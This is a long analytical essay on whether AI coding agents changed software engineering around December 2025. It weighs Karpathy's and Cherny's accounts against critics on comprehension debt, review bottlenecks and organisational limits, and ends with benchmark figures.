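Karpathy lists some open questions near the end of his notes. He asks what will happen to the "10X engineer", the programmer who is supposedly ten times as productive as an ordinary one, and thinks the gap may grow a lot. The ratio grows only if agents help the best programmers more than the rest. If average output tripled and the best programmers' output rose sixfold, for example, the ratio would go from 10 to 20. Zvi expects roughly this. He thinks weak programmers, among whom he counts himself, will become reasonably capable, while the best learn to supervise swarms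 of agents and become "100X" engineers. A commenter in the thread that bigwheels started pointed out that the original tenfold figure compared the best programmers with the worst, not the average.

Karpathy also wonders whether generalists will increasingly outperform specialists, since models are better at filling in details than at "grand strategy". A generalist with an overall plan could leave the details to an agent. But the faults he lists suggest that specialists may still have an advantage, because they are more likely to notice when a detail is subtly wrong.

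Karpathy asks whether programming in future will feel like playing StarCraft (a war game in which the player commands many units at once), Factorio (a game about building automated factories) or music. He also asks how much of society is held back by a shortage of digital knowledge work. On Hacker News, one reader doubted that more programmers would do much for the economy, and another thought most of the remaining problems were political.

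### The "threshold of coherence"

Karpathy concludes that the abilities of agents, "Claude & Codex especially", had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025" and transformed software engineering. He doesn't define coherence, but he probably meant the ability to stay on track throughout a large task. In February he praised the models for "significantly higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity", as Willison quotes him, and for getting through long tasks.

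Gradual improvement in the models can produce a threshold of this kind. If a job has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the whole job about 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the job about 78% of the time. A user would hardly notice an improvement of 1.5 percentage points on a single step, but it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can often repair their mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

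*LLM Coding Notes* and most other reproductions of the thesis have "phase shift", while The Decoder and Crnjanski have "phase change". Karpathy appears to have written "phase shift", but "phase change" is the better metaphor. In physics, a phase shift is a displacement between two waves, and he evidently meant something like a phase change, such as water freezing.

Other errors are more serious. AI Paper Delta's summary says Karpathy coined "sleepwalking" for shipping code one doesn't understand, and that he writes core algorithms and security-sensitive code himself. Neither claim is in the notes, and the second conflicts with his advice to let the agent write an algorithm and then optimise it. *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* misquotes his "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" as a "careless, impatient, but very knowledgeable junior developer". *Andrej Karpathy: The AI Workflow Shift Explained*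 dates the turning point to December 2024, ten months before he told Patel that agents didn't work. gentic.news' *AI Agents Cross the Reliability Threshold* (2026) dates it to December 2026, though the article was published in February 2026.

Karpathy thought the models' intelligence had suddenly got "quite a bit ahead of all the rest of it", meaning the connections to other tools and sources of knowledge, the way organisations arrange their work, and the spread of the technology to new users. He expected 2026 to be a "high energy year" while the industry caught up.

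## The view that agents can write all of the code

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on X to Karpathy's January notes. Cherny said that Claude had written 100% of his code for more than two months and that "I don't even make small edits by hand". He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, as Nolan reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026).

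In December, Cherny posted figures for 30 days of his work, which Willison (2025) quotes. He merged 259 pull requests, about nine a day, containing 497 commits (saved sets of changes), and Claude Code running Opus 4.5 wrote every line. He added about 40,000 lines, or around 150 per pull request, and removed about 38,000. Since the total grew by only about 2,000 lines, much of the work was probably rewriting existing code, which is some evidence against the suspicion that agents are only good at starting new projects.

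By late January he was working two to three times as fast. Twenty-seven pull requests in a ten-hour day is one every 22 minutes, which leaves little time to watch the code closely.

Cherny does much of his supervising before Claude writes anything. According to InfoQ (2026), he starts in plan mode and revises the plan with Claude until he likes it. Then he switches to a setting that accepts edits automatically, and Claude can usually finish the job in one attempt. He also has Claude add lessons from colleagues' pull requests to the team's CLAUDE.md, which in January held about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Karpathy had found that a few simple instructions in such a file didn't stop the agents' bad habits. Cherny's file isn't long either, but it collects lessons from one codebase, which may be why he gets more out of it.

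### What the 100% counts

An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon gave the same figure as Cherny: "100%, I don't write code anymore." Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder, gave an account closer to Karpathy's, saying that agents went from doing about 20% of the coding to about 80% in December. His numbers are so similar to those in the January notes that he may have borrowed them. Brockman, Cherny and Karpathy also move in the same circles, so their accounts are not fully independent. All three attended Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), which the investment firm held in San Francisco on 20 April.

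Cherny, roon and Brockman also work for companies that sell coding agents. This gives them a reason to praise the tools, and they use them in unusually good conditions. Willison notes that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases only the ones they keep using.

Cherny's figure for the whole company is harder to accept than the one for his own code. He said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, but Nolan reports that a company spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, and the share for Claude Code's own code at about 90%. In a podcast quoted in *Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code*, Cherny said that Claude Code wrote about 80% of the code at Anthropic on average.

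The remaining 10% to 30% of the code may matter more than its size suggests, because people may still write by hand what agents get wrong. A team could have agents write 90% of its lines and still spend most of the week on the other 10%.

Cherny expected most of the industry to report figures like his within months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a bolder prediction at Davos earlier in January, saying that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

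### Better models, and agents that review agents

Cherny responded to the faults Karpathy had listed by saying that better models would write better code and that agents could review other agents' code. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June he was describing the work as a series of bottlenecks. Once Claude wrote the code, the bottleneck was reviewing it, so Anthropic had several copies of Claude, each with a different persona, review pull requests together. Cherny said they caught "pretty much every bug", though people disagree about how well such review works. A person at Anthropic still approved each change. The bottleneck then moved to security and keeping the code maintainable, and Anthropic gave Claude regular jobs for both.

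By July, Claude was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product pull requests through a connection to the chat program Slack. But Willison reports that engineers still reviewed critical changes themselves and relied more on automatic review for the product's "outer layers". Cherny's 100% is the share of code written by AI, so it doesn't measure how much of that code people read.

He now uses far more agents than Karpathy, who works with a few windows beside an IDE. He was managing a few hundred agents on the morning of the June conference, and he said he managed thousands or tens of thousands on some days. He also said that another copy of Claude writes the prompts in most Claude Code sessions.

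His main example was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The developer Jared Sumner had used Opus 4.8 to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The rewrite took six days, compared with an estimate of about a year for a human team. Lichtenberg warns companies not to expect the same, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. The job also suited agents because the new version could be checked against the old one, which served much the same purpose as the naive algorithm in Karpathy's notes.

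Anthropic made a similar claim to investors in November, before it sold shares to the public. In a video that Willison transcribed, the cofounder Tom Brown said that getting Claude to run on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said that this year the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with "basically no human intervention". Three days is a striking result, even though a company selling shares will naturally pick its best example. As with the Bun rewrite, the model had a working version to copy.

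Cherny's team now hires mostly generalists, because "the model can fill in the details" that specialists used to know. He expects generalists to start outperforming specialists, a question Karpathy had left open.

In a conversation with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, which Versolexis transcribed, Cherny called coding "largely solved". In a remark that Willison (2026) posted in February, he said Anthropic still hires developers because someone has to "prompt the Claudes", talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build. He evidently means that writing code is largely solved, which is a much smaller claim than saying software engineering is largely solved. By June, some new engineers had told him that they talked to Claude so much that they didn't get to meet their colleagues as often.

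### Karpathy's one-sentence weekend project

Karpathy moved towards Cherny's position over the next two months. In February he described a video dashboard for his home cameras that began with a single instruction, which gu-log reproduces. In it, he gave the agent the address and password of his DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work, listed the jobs, from setting up the login keys to writing the report, and told the agent to "test everything" and make notes for itself. The agent looked up solutions online when it ran into problems, and Karpathy didn't have to step in.

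This is programming in English, but few English speakers could have written the instruction, because it required choosing the server software and the model and listing the tasks in a sensible order. Karpathy mostly gave the agent steps, although in January he had advised people to give agents success criteria instead. The design was largely his own, and the agent saved him a weekend of tedious work carrying it out.

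Karpathy seems to have held much the same view. When someone asked how beginners would get on, he replied that people go faster if they understand what the AI is doing for them and which parts are hard. He wrote, "It's not magic, it's delegation." He also thought that deep technical expertise might be worth even more than before. The Decoder reports that in the original post he still listed judgement, taste and oversight among the things agents needed from people.

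In another reply, he went further than in the January notes, writing that the goal was to put agents into longer loops and "remove yourself as the bottleneck". He recalled the saying "Every action is error" from Tesla, where he had led the Autopilot team, so the action was probably a driver taking over from the car. Applied to coding, the saying implies that every interruption is a flaw in the setup, even when an agent stops to ask a question, though in October he had complained that models didn't ask enough.

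### "I don't think I've typed like a line of code"

When explaining the term "agentic engineering", Karpathy said the new default is that "you are not writing the code directly 99% of ..." (quoted in Noqta, 2026). He kept the word "engineering" because he thought supervising agents took skill and expertise. In March he told Sarah Guo on the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December. Ma (2026) took the remark at face value in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*.

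Karpathy's March statement is hard to reconcile with his January notes, in which he described editing code by hand in his IDE and attributed 20% of his December coding to edits and touch-ups. He was speaking loosely in March, and he qualified the statement with "probably". Agents' share of his code very likely rose between January and March, but he was giving his impressions when he put it at 80%, then 99%, then all of it.

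Karpathy said he spent 16 hours a day directing agents, in what he called a "state of AI psychosis". He felt nervous if he had not used up his subscriptions. He would have two agents build new features that didn't interfere with each other while others did research or wrote plans. Then he reviewed their work as well as he could, "depending on how much you care about that code". He had applied a similar standard in January, when he paid the closest attention to code he cared about.

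By this time his home automation project had become Dobby, an agent named after the house-elf in *Harry Potter*. He sent it WhatsApp messages to control the lights, heating, blinds and pool, and it sent him a picture when a delivery van arrived. But he had not given it access to his email or calendar, because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of agents' security and privacy.

### Autoresearch

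Karpathy built autoresearch to take himself out of the loop altogether. He used it for his two-day run in March, when an agent adjusted the training code of a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the training code, about 630 lines of Python, all of which the agent may change. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

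Data Science Dojo describes the loop:

1. The agent reads the instructions and all of the training code.
2. It decides what to try and edits the code.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the model's score and how much memory the training used.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

The score measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data, in bits per byte. A byte is one letter in plain English text. If the text has n bytes, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the bytes that actually came next, then:

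bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

A model that gives every correct byte a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 scores 2, so lower is better. Real models usually predict several letters at once, but dividing by the number of bytes allows a fair comparison of models that split up the text differently.

The start of a run might look like this, with invented numbers:

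| Experiment | Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 0 | None | 1.000 | Starting point |
| 1 | Larger optimizer steps | 1.012 | Undo |
| 2 | Stronger pull of parameters towards zero | 0.994 | Keep |
| 3 | Wider model | 0.997 | Undo |
| 4 | Longer averaging of past gradients | 0.991 | Keep |

The agent undoes experiment 3 even though its score is better than the starting point, because experiment 2 had already reached 0.994.

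In Karpathy's run, 20 of 700 experiments led to improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. The low rate hardly mattered because each failure took a few minutes of computer time and none of Karpathy's. He had argued in October that agents needed several nines of reliability, but autoresearch works with less than 90% reliability because the program can check every attempt itself.

The same code can score slightly differently from one run to the next, so a few of 700 experiments may improve the score by luck, and keeping every improvement would keep those changes too. Karpathy found that the 20 changes also made a larger model train 11% faster. That would be unlikely if the original gains were all luck, though some of the 20 may have contributed nothing.

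Karpathy had not expected the agent to succeed. He had two decades of experience and had already tuned the code by hand, but when he left the agent running overnight, it found things he had missed. He had forgotten to apply weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to one part of the model, and he had not properly tuned the settings that control how the optimizer averages past gradients.

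Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that AI labs had used for years to tune models automatically. Karpathy replied that one of the best-known AutoML methods was "totally useless by comparison", since his agent could write any code it liked, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. His results partly support both sides. An older program could have found better optimizer settings once somebody told it which ones to vary, but it would have been much less likely to notice that Karpathy had left something out.

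Lütke also left autoresearch running overnight, on a model that used Shopify's internal data, and he reported a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. For his work on Liquid, he had 974 tests to catch breaking changes, and Willison thinks the project would have been impossible without them.

Karpathy expected all the leading AI labs to do this. He acknowledged that their training code was far larger than his 630 lines, but called the rest "just engineering". Two months later he joined Anthropic, partly to work on this. He also claimed that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. That covers a lot of software, but not qualities that nobody has found a good way to measure, such as how easy code is to understand.

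### "It works, but it is gross"

Karpathy came close to Cherny's view at the Sequoia event in April but qualified it heavily. He said that in December the code "just came out fine" and that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected it. But he also said that looking at the code sometimes gave him "a heart attack", and that it could be bloated, copy-pasted and brittle. "It works, but it is gross," he said. These remarks are in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which includes a transcript that an AI model tidied up. Karpathy read the result and found no glaring mistakes.

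Both remarks could be true if Karpathy had stopped correcting code partly because he no longer minded ugly code. He had spent his December break on what he called "infinite side projects", and ugly code does little harm in a program that only its author uses.

He also described a serious mistake an agent made in MenuGen, his app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users log in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment company, and the agent matched each payment to an account by email address. If a customer logs in with a personal address and pays with a work address, Stripe takes the money, but the app finds no matching account and the customer never receives the credits. A test that uses the same address for both would miss the bug. Karpathy's solution was to give every user a permanent ID and attach payments to it, and he thought a person still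 had to insist on design choices like this.

Karpathy compared agents to interns and wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, the plan and the overall design. This is fairly close to what Cherny does in plan mode. By this point, both men think people need to write hardly any code, but Karpathy is much more troubled by what the agents produce.

Karpathy thought agents performed unevenly because AI labs can train a model intensively on anything that can be checked automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests. Labs also concentrate on the skills that customers pay for. Working code meets both conditions. He suspected that elegant code was missing from the training rewards, or that the rewards for it weren't good enough, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing this.

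### A map of the United States, with gaps

By the summer Karpathy was working for Anthropic and sounded less worried. In June he wrote of Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", and said his demand for software was growing as a result.

In November, Karpathy had Claude Opus 5.5 build an interactive map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026), Claude wrote about 45,000 lines in seven hours, using 31 public data sources. That is more than five times the length of nanochat, which had taken him over a month, although nanochat's code was far denser. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 90 hours to read the map's code.

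The system could combine 31 sources of data, but its map left out several states and territories, an odd mistake that many schoolchildren would have spotted.

Migdał (2026), who is outside Anthropic, had tried a similar experiment in October. In *I gave Opus 5.5 one prompt and six hours*, Migdał had the same model create an interactive visualisation of Italo Calvino's novel *Invisible Cities*, and thought the model was a leap forward in design. With the earlier Opus 4.8, a different visualisation had started well but needed a lot of frustrating work to remove clichés and overlapping elements. So the claim that Opus 5.5 can do good work for hours from one prompt does not come only from Karpathy's employer. Both projects were demonstrations, though, and a mistake in either would do little harm.

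### Whose fault is a failure?

The best argument for this view is that failures increasingly come from how people direct agents, and less from the models' limits. On No Priors, Karpathy said that when something didn't work, it usually felt like a "skill issue", perhaps because he had written poor instructions or hadn't given the agent a good enough way to remember things. Guo found this empowering, because people can get better at directing agents.

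For example, Karpathy could have asked for a test that compared the map with a list of all the states and territories, and the agent would very probably have found the missing states and added them. Telling the agent to identify users by a permanent ID would likewise have prevented the MenuGen bug. If the same model succeeds with better instructions, it already had the ability. This would also help explain why Cherny, whose team built the tool, gets so much more out of it than most people.

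But the right instruction is easy to think of after seeing the mistake. Someone who didn't know why email addresses make bad identifiers would not have thought to forbid them, so the skill in question is often ordinary engineering knowledge. Anyone can also blame the instructions for any failure, just as people could blame the training data in October, so the explanation is convincing only when better instructions solve the problem.

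Agents did not write all of the code for MicroGPT, Karpathy's attempt to fit the training and running of a small language model into a single, very simple Python file. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify the code further, and "it just couldn't". He has been training neural networks for two decades and knew exactly what he wanted, so a lack of skill on his part was probably not the problem.

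## The sceptical view: the change is overstated or its costs are hidden

Karpathy had to do the hardest part of MicroGPT himself. Many programmers think most serious software has a part like that, and that it largely determines how long the work takes. Few of the critics reject coding agents outright. Most use them regularly, and some say agents write nearly all the code for their side projects.

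### The last fifth of the work

Addy Osmani, who worked for many years on Google's Chrome browser, responded to the January notes within a week. He had earlier described a "70% problem", in which AI got a program about 70% finished and left the hard part to people. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* he raises the figure to 80% or more for some projects, but he thinks the mistakes have become harder to catch. A team may not notice that an agent misunderstood the task until five pull requests depend on the mistake.

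Osmani's main worry is "comprehension debt", a term he credits to Jeremy Twei for code that works but that nobody on the team understands. In a recent case of his own, Claude wrote a feature he had been putting off for days, the tests passed, and he skimmed the code and merged it. "Three days later I couldn't explain how it worked," he writes. This becomes a problem when somebody has to change the feature or work out why it has failed.

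He thinks agents can do 80% of the coding for personal projects, early prototypes, startups with no old code and very small teams. Mature codebases are different because they depend on rules nobody has written down. Suppose an online shop never deletes an order, only marks it as cancelled, because its accountants need the records at the end of the year. An agent told to let customers remove old orders may well delete them. The tests pass, a reviewer too new to know the rule approves the change, and the accountants discover the loss only when they need the records. In a one-person project, the person instructing the agent would have known the rule.

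A Hacker News user called addisonj, in the thread that bigwheels started, thought of new and old software as stages that nearly all successful software goes through, rather than as separate markets. Addisonj had spent much of a career at companies whose product had outgrown the five people who knew it thoroughly and now needed a hundred engineers. Addisonj found this transition painful and suspected that AI might make it worse, at least for a while. If so, the comprehension debt from a weekend project built with agents would cause trouble once the project succeeds and more engineers have to work on it.

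Checking can also use up the time an agent saves. Another reader of the bigwheels thread, nunez, had Claude add receipt scanning to a home-made expense tracker. Claude needed two or three attempts, and the code worked well. But the feature used an OpenAI model to read the receipts, and correcting its mistakes often took longer than typing in the details, so nunez went back to entering them by hand. Nunez was also strongly tempted to tap "This looks correct" after barely a glance, which is more or less what Osmani did with his feature.

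Comprehension debt existed before AI, since programmers leave and their colleagues inherit code that nobody can explain. An agent can explain the code on request, and Osmani recommends asking it to. How much the debt matters depends on whether a person will ever need to understand the code, or whether agents can maintain it too, as Cherny expects. Osmani wavers on how long the underlying faults will last. He calls them "sometimes inherent to how these systems work", but later writes that they will lessen, though not disappear, as models improve. He also accepts that "the shift is real".

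Karpathy's nanochat, MicroGPT and home dashboard are all small enough for one person to know thoroughly, so a team of a hundred engineers can't learn much from his experience with them. One commenter on Osmani's essay dismissed Karpathy's opinion for a different reason, claiming that most AI researchers are mediocre software engineers, but that description poorly fits someone who led Tesla's Autopilot vision team for years.

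### "Add a button"

In February Cherny called coding "largely solved". *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners* (Studdert, 2026) reports that he had dropped the "largely" by the Sequoia event in April. The shorter version annoyed many programmers.

Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, accepts that models are increasingly able to turn a well-specified problem into working code. But in a large organisation, even an order to "add a button" requires people to first work out which team owns that part of the product, which security requirements apply, which other systems the button will affect, and why nobody has added it already. Mastykarz thinks this is why the same model can feel magical on a weekend project and "merely helpful" at a big company.

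A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If coding takes up a share p of the total time, and agents make coding s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of time spent coding | Overall speedup if coding is 10 times as fast | Overall speedup if coding takes no time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |

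Two people could truthfully report that agents write all of their code and still see very different gains, because the gain depends on how much of their work is coding. A hobbyist who spends 80% of the time coding could finish up to five times as fast, while an engineer who spends 20% of the week coding could get at most 25% more done, however good the agent.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but reviewing agents' code can add to it, and agents can take over some of it. Several of Mastykarz's questions have answers in the code or the company's documents, which an agent with access could look up. But the reason nobody has added the button may exist only in a colleague's memory. The formula also leaves out what Karpathy called expansion, the programs that nobody would have written without an agent.

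*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) is much angrier. Ewerlöf is a veteran developer who has built his own harness. He denies being against AI, but writes that people who think language models write decent code "don't understand how code works". He agrees that creating software has become much cheaper, but argues that most of the cost comes from keeping it reliable, secure and maintained once people depend on it. He reports that the essay drew 476 comments on Hacker News within three days, most of them favourable.

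He names four kinds of software whose code people don't strictly have to read:

- personal software
- prototypes that show whether an idea is feasible
- throwaway automation whose results a person can easily check
- AI that somebody deliberately uses as a weapon

Ewerlöf contrasts low-stakes software with software for hospitals, banks, cars and power plants. Most of what Karpathy built over his December break is low-stakes, so Ewerlöf could accept Karpathy's account of those weeks without changing his own view. For software between the extremes, he wants people to study the code more closely when many users depend on it, when a failure could spread to other systems, or when nobody would notice the failure quickly. Karpathy's advice to watch code "you actually care about" like a hawk is a less precise version of the same rule.

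Ewerlöf also argues that a person has to answer for what an AI does, because nobody can fine or imprison the AI, and that "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Taken literally, this would rule out most management, since chief executives answer for plenty of code they have never seen, though they can rely on employees who understand it and who can lose their jobs. In the bigwheels thread, one user suggested that an engineer is just as accountable for a pull request written with Claude Code as for one written in a text editor. That is fair if the engineer has read it. But the user coffeeaddict1 replied that someone directing agents, unlike the head of a human team, has no subordinates to hold accountable.

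His technical argument is weaker. He thinks coding will be among the last fields that current language models take over, because programs with errors in logic fail, and he says models succeed only because people built a loop that feeds the errors back to them. But this feedback is the kind of automatic check that Karpathy credited for agents' skill at coding. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the same reason for considering well-specified coding and related technical work "probably the single thing AI is best at."

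### Was code the hard part?

People who agree with Mastykarz and Ewerlöf often add that code was never the hard part of software. Rašić (2026) disputes this in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*. He asks why companies paid programmers so much if the job was easy, why product managers, who decide what to build, don't earn more than developers, and why software is "so damn buggy". He also says that very few of the programmers he has met want to talk to customers.

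High pay shows that coding skill was scarce and valuable, and Rašić is probably right that many programmers began to emphasise customers only recently. If coding was hard, agents that can do it are a big change, and sceptics can't make it smaller by calling the work trivial. Rašić doesn't conclude that the rest of the job is easy. He thinks good software needs both skills and that both will remain relevant.

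This reply doesn't answer Ewerlöf's better point, which doesn't assume that coding is easy. He regards code as a by-product of getting clear about a problem. *What Is Code?*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly argues that programmers discover the right concepts for a subject by writing and reshaping code, and that "passive review of generated code" is no substitute. In the shop example, a programmer writing the code to remove an order might have had to decide what "remove" meant, and asked the accountants. A good planning conversation with an agent could raise the same question, but only if the agent or the programmer thinks of it.

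Ball (2026) gives nearly the opposite reply in *What I believe about the future of software development*. He has a stake because he works on a coding agent called Amp. He agrees with the sceptics that knowing what to build will matter more than ever, and expects most bugs to be "you asked for the wrong thing" bugs. But he thinks people will stop reviewing code line by line because they won't find mistakes in it within a reasonable time. He has had models write 900 lines of C for a small electronic device, and the program compiled without an error and ran perfectly.

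Ball also sees "no proof" that good code will matter in future, since its main purpose was to be easy for people to work with. This argument is convincing for line lengths and other layout, but less so for structure. If a program calculates sales tax in 12 places, whoever changes the tax rate has to find all 12, and an agent can miss one just as a person can.

Ball and Ewerlöf disagree partly because they have different software in mind. Ball says performance doesn't matter in 99% of software, because hardly anyone uses that software. Ewerlöf is thinking of software that companies hire engineers to build, and he says most of it can't tolerate much risk. Both could be right, since programs that nobody depends on outnumber those that run banks.

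### Hearing it for the sixth time

Enthusiasts had said many times before December 2025 that coding AI had become useful. In the bigwheels thread, a programmer called Macha listed the tools that people had praised since 2023. Macha said that ChatGPT was wrong more than 70% of the time, that autocomplete kept guessing things Macha wasn't doing, and that by late 2025 agents could handle narrow, mechanical changes. Macha could understand why people who were "hearing it for the sixth time" ignored the claim that "it works now".

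This time Macha thought the claim was true. In early 2026 it had become possible to describe a feature, let the agent write it, review the code and send back corrections. But Macha's colleagues now pasted requirements into Claude or Cursor, an AI code editor, and submitted whatever passed the existing tests, without understanding much of it. Macha therefore had to review code they hadn't reviewed themselves. They had tested their code more, and were better prepared to support it, when they wrote it themselves.

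A success story persuades only people who care about the kind of software it describes. When someone in the same thread asked for an example of an agent doing exactly what its user wanted, Willison offered a plug-in he had built from his phone on a train and had checked closely enough to rule out serious design mistakes. A user called thefaux was unconvinced because most such examples were ordinary programs for storing and editing records. Willison replied that developers spend so much time on those programs that speeding up the work would be valuable enough, and he suspected that no example would convince thefaux.

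Wiblin opens *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence that he recorded in July, with Karpathy's change of mind. He says moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to the technology, so he turns to firmer evidence and finds problems with much of that too.

Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code to be as good as their own. Wiblin considers this weak evidence, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also reported that, in a test judged by AI models, its Mythos model would have suggested a better research direction than its researchers in 64% of cases. But the company had picked cases in which the researchers believed they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, Mythos had the better idea only 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in one decision out of ten, Mythos would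 have the better idea about 24% of the time overall.

He is similarly careful with the work of METR, a research group whose best-known estimate is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Wiblin passes on the group's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes. An employer can't hand over a job if the model always fails a third of the tasks in it, however cheap the attempts are.

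Wiblin's biggest doubt concerns messy work, where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin doesn't know how far training on checkable work such as code will improve models at work like Mona's. It is similarly uncertain whether better training rewards will produce elegant code, as Karpathy hopes, because elegance is hard to check.

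Wiblin still brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence by about a year. Useful agents had arrived sooner than he expected, and he didn't believe customers would spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. Sales are better evidence that a tool is useful than enthusiastic posts are, though a company can also buy one because its competitors have.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the best case for listening to enthusiasts anyway. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and AI researchers had both expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18. So people with a stake in AI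 can still forecast it well. But Todd assessed forecasts of AI progress, and someone can be right about what models can do and still be wrong about how much finished software their users will produce.

Sceptics also rely on testimony. In November a reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he also used it daily, and that he had long argued that models were less productive because they could not learn on the job. The reader's experience is no better as evidence than Cherny's, although the reader has less commercial interest in the matter.

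### Organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects on society to be large, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast those effects arrive. Both camps tend to assume that one must choose between fast progress and slow effects, and the three reject that choice. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include inventions as important as electricity and the internet.

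One complaint is that people who notice a bottleneck often stop thinking there. Someone who hears that AI will cure diseases may answer that clinical trials take years. That is true, but the next question is whether trials could be faster. In coding, the equivalent question is how a team could review agents' work differently once review has become the slow part. Cherny's team did this by using agents as reviewers, but few companies can reorganise that fast, and his team has the advantage of building the tool itself.

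Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits Karpathy's experience in February, when he asked agents simply to make nanochat better.

If they are right that organisations set the pace, the same model should change work much faster at a new company with ten employees than at an old bank. Someone could test this. Ball makes the same prediction and expects the gap between small and large companies to widen.

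### Where the positions part

Everyone here could accept Karpathy's 80% as a fair description of his own work and still disagree about these questions:

| Question | One answer | A competing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents improve abruptly at the end of 2025? | Karpathy: they crossed a threshold around December | Wiblin: AI kept to a fast trend that began in September 2024 |
| Do agents still guess when they should ask? | Cherny: after a good plan, Claude can usually finish in one attempt | Osmani: wrong assumptions persist despite plans and instruction files |
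| Do they write bloated code, and does it matter? | Ball: nobody has proved that good code will matter | Osmani: bloat will lessen but not disappear, and people pay for it later |
| Does more code mean more finished software? | Karpathy: yes, including programs nobody would otherwise have written | Osmani: review takes up much of the time saved |
| Must a person still read the code? | Ball: no, only the system as a whole needs human review | Ewerlöf: yes, wherever a mistake could cost money or lives |
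| Do programmers still need to write code themselves? | Ball: the craft will disappear | *What Is Code?*: writing code is part of how they think |
| How quickly will other programmers follow? | Cherny: most of the industry within months | Kapoor and colleagues: only as fast as organisations can change |

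## Did coding agents improve abruptly at the end of 2025?

Karpathy, who wrote of a "threshold of coherence", and many other programmers say that coding agents improved suddenly in the last weeks of 2025. Most measurements show models improving quickly since 2024, with no clear jump that winter, though Anthropic's models may have started improving faster around then. The programmers' accounts are compatible with these measurements, because a modest improvement can make an agent helpful when it had been a nuisance.

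### Thirty days of releases

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and released a version for its Codex agent the same week, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max*. Google announced Gemini 3 on 18 November (*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), and OpenAI announced GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max the next day (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, and OpenAI announced GPT‑5.2 on 11 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

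The companies tested most of these models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects:

| Release date (2025) | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---:|
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | 76.3% |
| 13 November | GPT-5.1-Codex | 73.7% |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 points above Sonnet 4.5 |
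| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% |

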